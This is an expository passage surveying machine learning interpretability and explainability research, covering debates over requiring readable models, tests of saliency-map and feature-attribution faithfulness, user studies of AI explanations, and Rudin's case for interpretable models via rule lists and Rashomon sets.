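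Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three criteria. The first, predictive accuracy, is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. They recommend checking it for each group of cases as well as on average. The second, descriptive accuracy or faithfulness, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. The third is relevance to the audience, because a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

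Errors in prediction and description can add up. Suppose a network correctly predicts whether a patient will survive for 90% of patients, and a short summary of the network agrees with it on 90% of patients. The summary could then be right about anywhere from 80% to 100% of them, depending on whether it disagrees with the network where the network is right or where it is wrong. When people read the tree directly, it is its own description, so its descriptive accuracy is perfect, but its predictive accuracy is slightly lower than the network's. Murdoch and colleagues say that descriptive accuracy can matter more when someone is auditing a model for fairness.

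However, the asthma pattern can meet all three criteria. It is in the data, the tree displays it exactly, and it is relevant to an insurer who wants to forecast deaths. Murdoch and colleagues also advise against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. This advice protects well against the Rashomon effect, but it would not rule out the asthma pattern, which is stable. Murdoch and colleagues treat causal inference as a separate subject. They say an interpretation can suggest a possible cause, but researchers then need other methods and experiments to confirm it.

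### The case against requiring interpretability

Some philosophers doubted that the field needed a definition. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can check whether a technical property such as simulatability captures it.

Krishnan's more practical argument is that people want interpretability for a further purpose, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision, and can often achieve that purpose in another way. Treating interpretability as the goal makes them overlook the alternatives. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, ProPublica's reporters calculated error rates without knowing the formula. A hospital could likewise compare the pneumonia network's predictions with actual deaths among men and women without understanding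 any of the network's parameters.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they can't explain, and that evidence that the treatments work justifies their use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works.

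Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much of the breast tissue as possible, on the theory that it would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually proved the theory wrong. Researchers also expected high doses of certain vitamins to prevent disease. One trial gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because cancer and death were both more common among them than in the comparison group.

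London concluded that hospitals should first compare a system's accuracy with that of the alternatives. Suppose the tree misses 30 of every 1,000 patients who need urgent care and the network misses 20. A hospital that chooses the tree because people can read it leaves ten more patients without that care. London would call this choice a "lethal prejudice" unless the tree has a benefit that outweighs the harm to those patients.

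Other sciences already rely on opaque predictors in this way. AlphaFold 2, a neural network, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart thinks the network's record justifies believing its next prediction, or at least believing that it will be very close to the truth.

### Replies to the sceptics

The comparison with aspirin depends on the kind of evidence supporting a model. A randomised trial of aspirin measures what happens when people take it, whereas test error measures only how well a model predicts outcomes under existing care. London asked for careful validation, and a trial in which hospitals used the network to decide on admissions might well reveal the asthma problem, but it would do so through the deaths of asthmatics. Someone who had read the tree would know about the problem beforehand and could prevent the trial. Interpretability here helps people decide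 which tests are needed and which are too dangerous to run, but it doesn't replace testing.

A similar reply applies to Krishnan, because a hospital can measure a harm directly only if someone has thought of it. The researchers on the original pneumonia project rejected their neural network because they worried about patterns they had not thought of, which is also what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant by an incomplete problem. This seems to be the best general argument for interpretability, but a reader recognises a dangerous pattern only with enough outside knowledge to find it strange.

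Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard answer the charge of lethal prejudice in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*. They point out that doctors may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and argue that this preference matters to designers. An opaque network that would prevent ten deaths may prevent just five if only half of the doctors follow it, fewer than the eight prevented by a readable model that everyone uses. This argument would no longer hold if doctors came to trust opaque systems.

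*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a model can still help doctors understand how it behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Experiments with users have produced mixed results on whether such explanations help in these ways.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues more pragmatically that opacity is a problem in medicine to the extent that it might prevent a model from working on new patients or prevent doctors from making good decisions with it. Researchers can measure both effects, so the two sides have something definite to disagree about. If a hospital found that the network worked well at three other sites and that its doctors used it sensibly, there would be few problems left for an explanation to solve.

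### Defining interpretability with symmetries

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tried to define interpretability as a set of conditions that anyone can check mathematically. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and a limited capacity for reasoning. A model is interpretable to this user if it gives the concepts the same meaning as the user does, bases its predictions only on those concepts, and combines them in ways the user can follow.

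Each condition becomes a symmetry, a rule about what must stay the same when something else changes. Suppose a model scores a picture of an apple for concepts such as size and roundness. Agreement about meaning requires that any change to the picture that raises the user's score for a concept also raises the model's score for it. If someone enlarges the apple, the model's score for size must rise, though it doesn't matter by how much.

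Dependence on the concepts alone requires that

f(z′) = f(z) whenever c(z′) = c(z)

Turning the apple upside down changes the pixels but not its size or roundness, so the prediction must not change. The prediction is therefore a function of the concept scores.

The condition on how the model combines concepts varies with the user. If the user can follow only straight lines, the function has to satisfy

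f(c) = ½·[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)] for every δ

The function f(c) = c passes this test. For f(c) = c², the right-hand side is c² + δ², so it fails.

Conditions like these can expose problems that an informal definition would miss. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image with increasing amounts of red and tested whether three models that handle both images and text could rank them by redness. The models disagreed in most cases and were often wrong, and two of them could change their answer when the images swapped places. A reader therefore can't assume that "red" in such a model's explanation refers to what people call red. Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether a language model's predictions depended on the reasoning it wrote out. The model scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means complete dependence and 1 means the worst possible violation.

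Decision trees get no credit for any of the three conditions in the paper's comparison of methods, because a tree algorithm accepts whatever features it is given and so can't guarantee that users will understand them. But the pneumonia tree meets all three conditions for doctors, because they know what age and asthma are and can follow two questions.

The pneumonia network nearly meets the three conditions too. Doctors understand its 46 features, and its predictions depend on nothing else. It differs from the tree only on the condition about combining concepts, which requires someone to specify in advance which functions a doctor can follow. Barbiero and colleagues accept this requirement. They hold that whether a model meets a given set of conditions can be settled mathematically, but that the choice of conditions depends on the user and calls for studies of people. They also leave open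 whether their three conditions are enough. Krishnan's objection therefore still applies to the choice of conditions, although people who disagree about that choice can now say exactly which conditions they dispute.

There is also a problem with the claim that a model can meet the conditions without becoming less accurate. Barbiero and colleagues preserve accuracy by adding a second component, the residual, which can use information outside the concepts. The prediction can then change with the apple's texture while its size and roundness stay the same, so the model as a whole violates the condition on dependence. The part that remains when the residual is off meets the condition, but it is a different function from the accurate model. In their experiments with small language models, a model with concepts and no residual had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one, meaning it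 was much worse at predicting the next word. Switching off a residual had a similar effect.

### Separating interpretability from explainability

Researchers often use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, and those who distinguish them do so differently. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, who prefers readable models to explanations of opaque ones, uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler almost reverse this usage in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026). For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure and how it arrives at an output, while explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what they understand about the model to existing knowledge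 of the subject.

Newton's law of gravity shows the difference between interpretability and explainability. The force between two masses is G·m1·m2/r², and a reader can see from the formula that doubling the distance r divides the force by four. This would be just as clear if the constant G had a different value, so interpretability doesn't depend on the facts about gravity. A model can be interpretable without being explainable. Astronomers describe the density of a dark matter halo, the invisible mass surrounding a galaxy, with a simple formula. They know how each parameter changes the curve but can't explain why halos have that shape. Gambhir and colleagues think a model generally can't be explainable without being interpretable, because people have to understand some part of a model before they can relate it to anything.

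Gambhir and colleagues count shallow decision trees as potentially both interpretable and explainable. The pneumonia tree is certainly interpretable, but whether its asthma branch is explainable depends on the reader. Someone who knows only that asthma makes pneumonia worse will find the branch baffling, while someone who also knows that these hospitals send asthmatics to intensive care can explain it. Gambhir and colleagues would call the network barely interpretable. If a post hoc method showed that the network predicts a lower risk for asthmatics, the second reader could explain that part of its behaviour in the same way.

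This distinction is helpful because it separates what people can learn by studying a model from what they must already know. But an explanation that fits existing knowledge can still be false. Surgeons could explain why radical mastectomy should work, for example, and their explanation turned out to be wrong. Gambhir and colleagues make a related point about measures of feature importance, which can show that a model relies on the features physicists expected but not that the model is correct.

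Unexpected results are harder still to judge. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist who knows only Newton's theory and uses an algorithm to find a formula for gravitational energy. It returns

V(r) = −G·M·m/r + α/r³

The extra term, α/r³, might be the result of a flaw in how the algorithm weighs simplicity, a reason to distrust the model, or a sign that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a term of this form for orbiting bodies, but the physicist could not have learned that from the formula. Gambhir and colleagues advise scientists to decide before they see a result what would make them reject the model, investigate further or announce a discovery, because otherwise they can easily justify whatever appears. Gambhir and colleagues also say it is an open question whether their definitions are good.

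The heater's Model B, x1 + x2, is a simple test of both 2026 proposals. It is a straight-line function of two numbers that everyone understands, so it meets all of Barbiero and colleagues' conditions for an ordinary user. It is also as interpretable as a model can be in the physicists' sense. Only the physicists' requirement of explainability gives a reader reason to suspect the model, because someone who knows how heaters work will find no explanation for the weight it gives to the display.

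## Testing whether explanations are accurate and useful, 2018 to 2026

An explanation of an opaque model can be inaccurate, or it can be accurate and still not help anyone. Researchers have tested for both problems, starting with saliency maps, which are meant to mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's score. They had often considered how good the maps looked when designing them. But a map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right even if the highlighting has nothing to do with how the network recognises birds.

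### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test. A trained network can no longer recognise anything once its weights are replaced with random numbers, so a saliency map that reflects what it learned should change. They randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and recalculated the maps after each step. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

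| Method | What it calculates for each pixel | Map after scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope of the class score | Changes |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from the slopes at the network's last convolutional layer | Changes |
| Guided BackProp | The slope, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided BackProp | Hardly changes |
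| Gradient × input | The slope times the pixel's value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | The average slope between a blank image and the real one, times the change in the pixel | Looks similar, but the signs change |

The last two methods multiply each slope by the pixel's own value, so the outline of the bird remains visible even when the slopes are random. The signs show whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", and after scrambling they were almost unrelated to the original signs. Someone who looked only at the map's brightness would probably miss this.

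In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, but Guided BackProp still marked most of a digit as evidence for the network's answer. Scientists can't use a map to learn how scans and diagnoses are related if it stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled diagnoses.

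Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Edges often outline the object in a photograph, so a viewer can easily mistake them for the parts of the image the network relied on.

Later researchers found that the results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided BackProp highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one object in the middle, a correct map and a map of edges may cover the same area, which makes them hard for any test to tell apart. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated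 the original test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to scrambling the weights. This is a low standard, however, because a method could pass by changing arbitrarily whenever the weights change.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The data scientists cared most about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. They mostly ignored differences in the numerical values, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

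Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the k most important features according to two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both lists) / k

If two explanations each list five features and share three, their agreement is 0.6. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. The study compared LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients.

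For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Agreement was better, though uneven, on the COMPAS data, which had only seven features. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

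Two methods can conflict without either being wrong, because they may be measuring different things. For example, where a score has levelled off, a feature can have a slope of zero and a large Shapley value, and both numbers are correct. The user has to know which one is relevant to their question. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved the conflicts. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

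*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of checking a model. Agreement would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can't reliably show how a prediction would respond if one feature changed, although people often use them for this. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits it gives to features add up to the difference between this prediction and the average for a comparison group, a property Lundberg and Lee called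 local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own contribution.

In an invented example, two models predict an applicant's risk of default from income alone. The applicant earns €30,000, and everyone in the comparison group earns €50,000.

| Income | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| €30,000 (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |
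| €31,000 | 19% | 21% |
| €50,000 (the comparison group) | 12% | 12% |

Completeness fixes the credit for income at 20 − 12 = 8 percentage points in both models. But earning €1,000 more would lower the applicant's risk in Model P and raise it in Model Q, so the applicant can't tell from the credit which way the risk would move. Credits can also differ between models that behave the same near the applicant. If Model P predicted 5% at €50,000 but was unchanged around €30,000, the credit would be 15. The same problem arises in models with many features because, by linearity, the credit for income is still 8 if a model adds separate contributions from other features to either column.

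The theorem also assumes that some of the comparison group lie outside the range the user is asking about, as the people on €50,000 do here. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour within that range with a simple bent line outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

Suppose a user looks at the credits and decides whether a prediction rises or falls with a feature near some case. Under these assumptions, the user's lowest chance of being right among all models where it rises, plus the lowest among all models where it falls, is at most 1. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, since its chance of being right is always ½. The same limit applies to deciding whether the prediction responds to the feature at all near that case.

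This result covers the worst case, and models trained in practice might be easier to explain. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested what happened when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images, but that test concerned single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions.

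These mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of survival. The theorem shows that a value of zero doesn't justify this conclusion even about the model, let alone about patients.

This theorem concerns a single fixed model, without retraining. The instability Caraker and colleagues proved arises when equally good models use correlated features differently. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that correlated features cause problems even for very simple functions, but proved that credits for groups of features can succeed where credits for single features fail. In the heater example, one credit of 4 for the dial and display together would be correct for both Model A and Model B.

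### Narrower questions that the methods can answer

A method that fails as a general account of a model can still answer a more limited question. For a linear model, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover how the prediction responds to each feature. For other smooth models, the gradient shows whether the prediction responds to a very small change in a feature.

For larger changes, the most dependable approach is to change the input and run the model again. The invented borrower who wanted to know the predicted risk without the high debts needs only one such query, but an auditor may need many more. Bilodeau and colleagues considered an auditor checking whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model that reads X-rays. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate, a test with about 20,000 queries will detect, more than 90% of the time, that changing the pixels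 by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, and it will never raise a false alarm.

Shapley values can also show that a model uses a feature somewhere. If the calculation breaks the links between features, a feature that the model ignores everywhere gets exactly zero, so a nonzero value proves that the model depends on the feature. A value of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores it, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. An auditor can therefore use these values to detect that a model relies on a suspicious feature, but not to rule this out.

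Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in a similar way with the message headers. They didn't have to trust its exact coefficients, because they could check their suspicion by retraining the classifier.

### Showing people the whole model

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people make decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. All these groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

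In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

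The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for them were far too high. People who saw the coefficients had the information needed to notice this, yet for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who saw no coefficients. The later experiments investigated why.

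| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | People corrected the large mistake less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Same result |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | People corrected mistakes better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual | With the note, the disadvantage almost disappeared |

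Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the apartment's odd layout because the coefficients gave them too much to take in. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. They also suggest a simple remedy, since a short warning about unusual cases helped people notice the mistake more than displaying the entire model did. The participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, so the findings may not apply to specialists who study a model for its own sake, as the pneumonia researchers did.

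### Explanations and wrong advice

By 2020 many studies had reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a weakness in the studies they reviewed. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people, and it would have done better without them. These are four of the results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with explained AI |
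|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, another study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the AI is this much more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad.

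Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and written arguments for the reasoning questions. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

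People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. For example, if explanations lead to four more correct answers in the 80 cases where the AI is right and four fewer in the 20 where it is wrong, the total doesn't change. Bansal and colleagues also explained the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure, to try to make people more careful, but this didn't significantly improve the results either.

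### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies measured how often people chose correctly between predefined options. The effects are standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. The last column converts these effects, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

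| Comparison | Participants | Effect | Share of the comparison group that the average person with explained AI outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 70% |
| Explained AI against AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 54% |

The explanations therefore add very little to the benefit of the AI's predictions. Even 0.09 may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that excluded many participants after the experiment, and 0.05 in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, included zero. Haag found no reliable difference between credits for features, similar examples and counterfactual explanations.

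The average effect was close to zero, but results varied between studies, so explanations may help on some tasks and do harm on others. The meta-analysis left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it doesn't show whether people can learn from explanations and later do better by themselves, which was Michie's highest criterion for machine learning.

Results for generative AI are not clearly different from those for earlier AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is weak evidence that explanations help, because Vaccaro and colleagues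 did not compare the same AI with and without explanations, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. They describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

Fluent explanations may make it harder for people to improve on an AI's answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations from a language model, but lower with explanations written to persuade.

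An explanation can help only if it contains something useful that the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on this basis. Explanations reliably helped people spot fake hotel reviews, a task on which people alone do little better than chance. They added almost nothing when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little information that people lacked. A developer can estimate how much useful new information an explanation offers before running an experiment, and drop the explanation if it offers none.

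Another approach is to train explanations on how people respond to them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected people's decisions about whether a person or an AI had written a text, built a simulator of those decisions, and used it to train a language model's explanations. People who saw the resulting explanations were right 63.8% of the time. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but none raised their accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. The method rewards explanations for their effect on decisions, so its success does not show that they are faithful.

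The researchers also tested a language model in place of the human participants. With the untrained explanations, it identified 76.4% of the texts correctly, while people with the same explanations did little better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the language model could already recognise AI-written text. A developer who tested the explanations only on the language model would have concluded that they worked.

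## Whether accurate models have to be opaque, 2019 to 2026

Nobody would need a separate explanation of an opaque model if a readable one predicted equally well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that such a readable model often exists for the decisions that courts, hospitals and lenders make. She also argues that people shouldn't rely on explanations of opaque models for these decisions, even when the explanations seem accurate.

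### The case against explaining opaque models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin defined an explanation as a second, simpler model meant to reproduce most of an opaque model's behaviour. If the two models always agree, people can use the simple one instead, and if they sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong in those cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and the people who receive explanations can't tell whether theirs is wrong. Rudin concluded that people should make consequential decisions with inherently interpretable models, because such a model's calculation is itself the explanation.

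An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American criminal records, so a rule that predicts arrest because a defendant is black could match many predictions of a model that never uses race. Rudin thought the regression that ProPublica fitted to the COMPAS scores had this flaw.

She had practical objections as well. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to consider that separately, and they may not know to do so if they can't see the formula. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

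### Whether a partial account is enough

Rudin's dilemma assumes that an explanation has to stand in for the whole model. Many useful explanations are much narrower and can be true without being complete. For example, the hypothetical lender can tell its borrower that the predicted risk would have been 14% without the high debts, which is exactly right even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

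Rudin replied that incomplete explanations are often useless. She showed saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". She also doubted that counterfactual explanations are sufficient. An applicant might qualify for a loan by reducing debts by $5,000 and increasing savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender doesn't know which is easier for the applicant, so it doesn't know which to mention.

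These are good reasons to be careful with partial accounts, but one of Rudin's own examples shows that a partial account can be enough. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images to indicate the type of X-ray machine. Rudin wrote that the developers would have noticed this with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". An auditor looking for such a fault needs only one true fact about the network, and can check it by covering the word and running the network again.

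The dilemma has more force when people have to rely on the explanation of each decision, as defendants and loan applicants do. Even then, the choice is simple for a court or lender only if a readable model is about as accurate as the opaque one. Much of Rudin's case therefore depends on her claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth.

### Three rules and COMPAS

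Her best-known example comes from the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced a program called CORELS, which found this list for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years:

| Check in this order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male and aged 18 to 20 | Will reoffend |
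| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences | Will reoffend |
| More than three previous offences | Will reoffend |
| Anyone else | Will not reoffend |

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, as in this experiment, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the training error by at least half a percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest value that any extension of an unfinished list could reach. If this is worse than the value of the best complete list so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its extensions. When it has nothing left to check, it has proved that no other list built from the available conditions does better on the training data. Older tree algorithms choose one question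 at a time and can't give this guarantee.

Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten splits of the data and got lists that differed slightly, mainly in their age ranges. On average, the lists correctly predicted about 66.5% of test cases, and COMPAS about 66.0%. The difference is negligible, since accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points between splits.

Matching COMPAS is not a demanding standard. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, people who were shown the correct answer after each case predicted reoffending with 64% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. COMPAS may not be complex either. Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it, so the comparison is mainly evidence against secrecy.

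Random forests and boosted trees, which are a better test of whether complexity improves accuracy, were not significantly more accurate than the rule lists. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each grown to correct the errors of the ones before it. However, Angelino and colleagues ran both methods with default settings, on features already reduced to yes-or-no conditions, which may have lowered the methods' accuracy.

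Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. CORELS could have used race in one version of the experiment, but none of the best lists did. Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 previous offences, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone can see how the three rules turn those differences into different error rates and argue about whether a court should use the rules.

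### Many good models and a few simple ones

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon effect. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque predictor of loan default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several kinds of model on the same data:

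| Model | Test accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Readable two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Most of these differences are within the variation between test sets, which was about two percentage points for accuracy. A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72%.

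The Rashomon set contains all the models in a class F whose loss is within ε of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

L is the average loss on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and the analyst chooses ε. If L is the share of wrong predictions and the best model is wrong in 27% of cases, then with ε = 0.01 the set includes every model in F that is wrong in at most 28%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

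Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked when such a set must contain a simple model. They began with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. If a share r of the complex class is good, the chance that at least one of n simple models is good is about

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 500 simple models, the chance that at least one is good is 99% if one complex model in a hundred is good, but only 5% if one in 10,000 is. A larger Rashomon ratio therefore makes it more likely that a good simple model exists.

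In practice, simple models are not a random sample, so the main theorem uses distance instead. Two models are close if their predictions differ little. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that the losses of two models a distance d apart differ by at most K·d for some constant K. Every model within ε/K of the best one is then in the Rashomon set. The theorem also assumes that every good complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If δ is no greater than ε/K, the best complex model has a simple model within δ that is also in the set. If the set has room for ten balls of radius δ that don't overlap, it contains at least ten simple models, one in each ball.

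The argument depends heavily on the assumption about distance. Shallow trees can approximate deeper ones well if the deeper trees mostly add small corrections, but not if the outcome depends on a complicated combination of many features. Semenova and colleagues acknowledged that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggested that if several very different algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a readable model.

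The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the simple model is true or even readable. In the heater example, 2·x1 and 2·x2 are equally simple and predict equally well, but the second uses only the display. And one class of trees can be mathematically simpler than another even though its trees are too large for anyone to read.

### How noise enlarges the set

A small calculation shows why noise could make the Rashomon set larger. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10% of cases and a simple one about 11.5%. With ε set at one percentage point, the simple model is outside the set. Now suppose that chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ. A model with error e then has an expected error of

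e·(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)·ρ = e + ρ·(1 − 2e)

If ρ is 0.2, the errors rise to 26% and 26.9%. Neither model has changed, but the difference between their errors has shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.9, and the simple model is now in the set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, proposed a longer route from noise to simple models, which includes what analysts do when they see a model overfitting:

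1. Noise makes the loss more variable. For a model with error e, the variance of the loss is e·(1 − e). In the example above, it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19 for the complex model.
2. The training error then becomes a less reliable guide to the error on new cases. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of one model's measured error rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. A flexible class contains many models, so it is more likely to contain one that fits the training data well by luck.
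3. The analyst notices that the chosen model does worse on the validation data and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four datasets, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, chose shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are good. The researchers found this pattern in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The argument about distance then suggests that even simpler good models exist.

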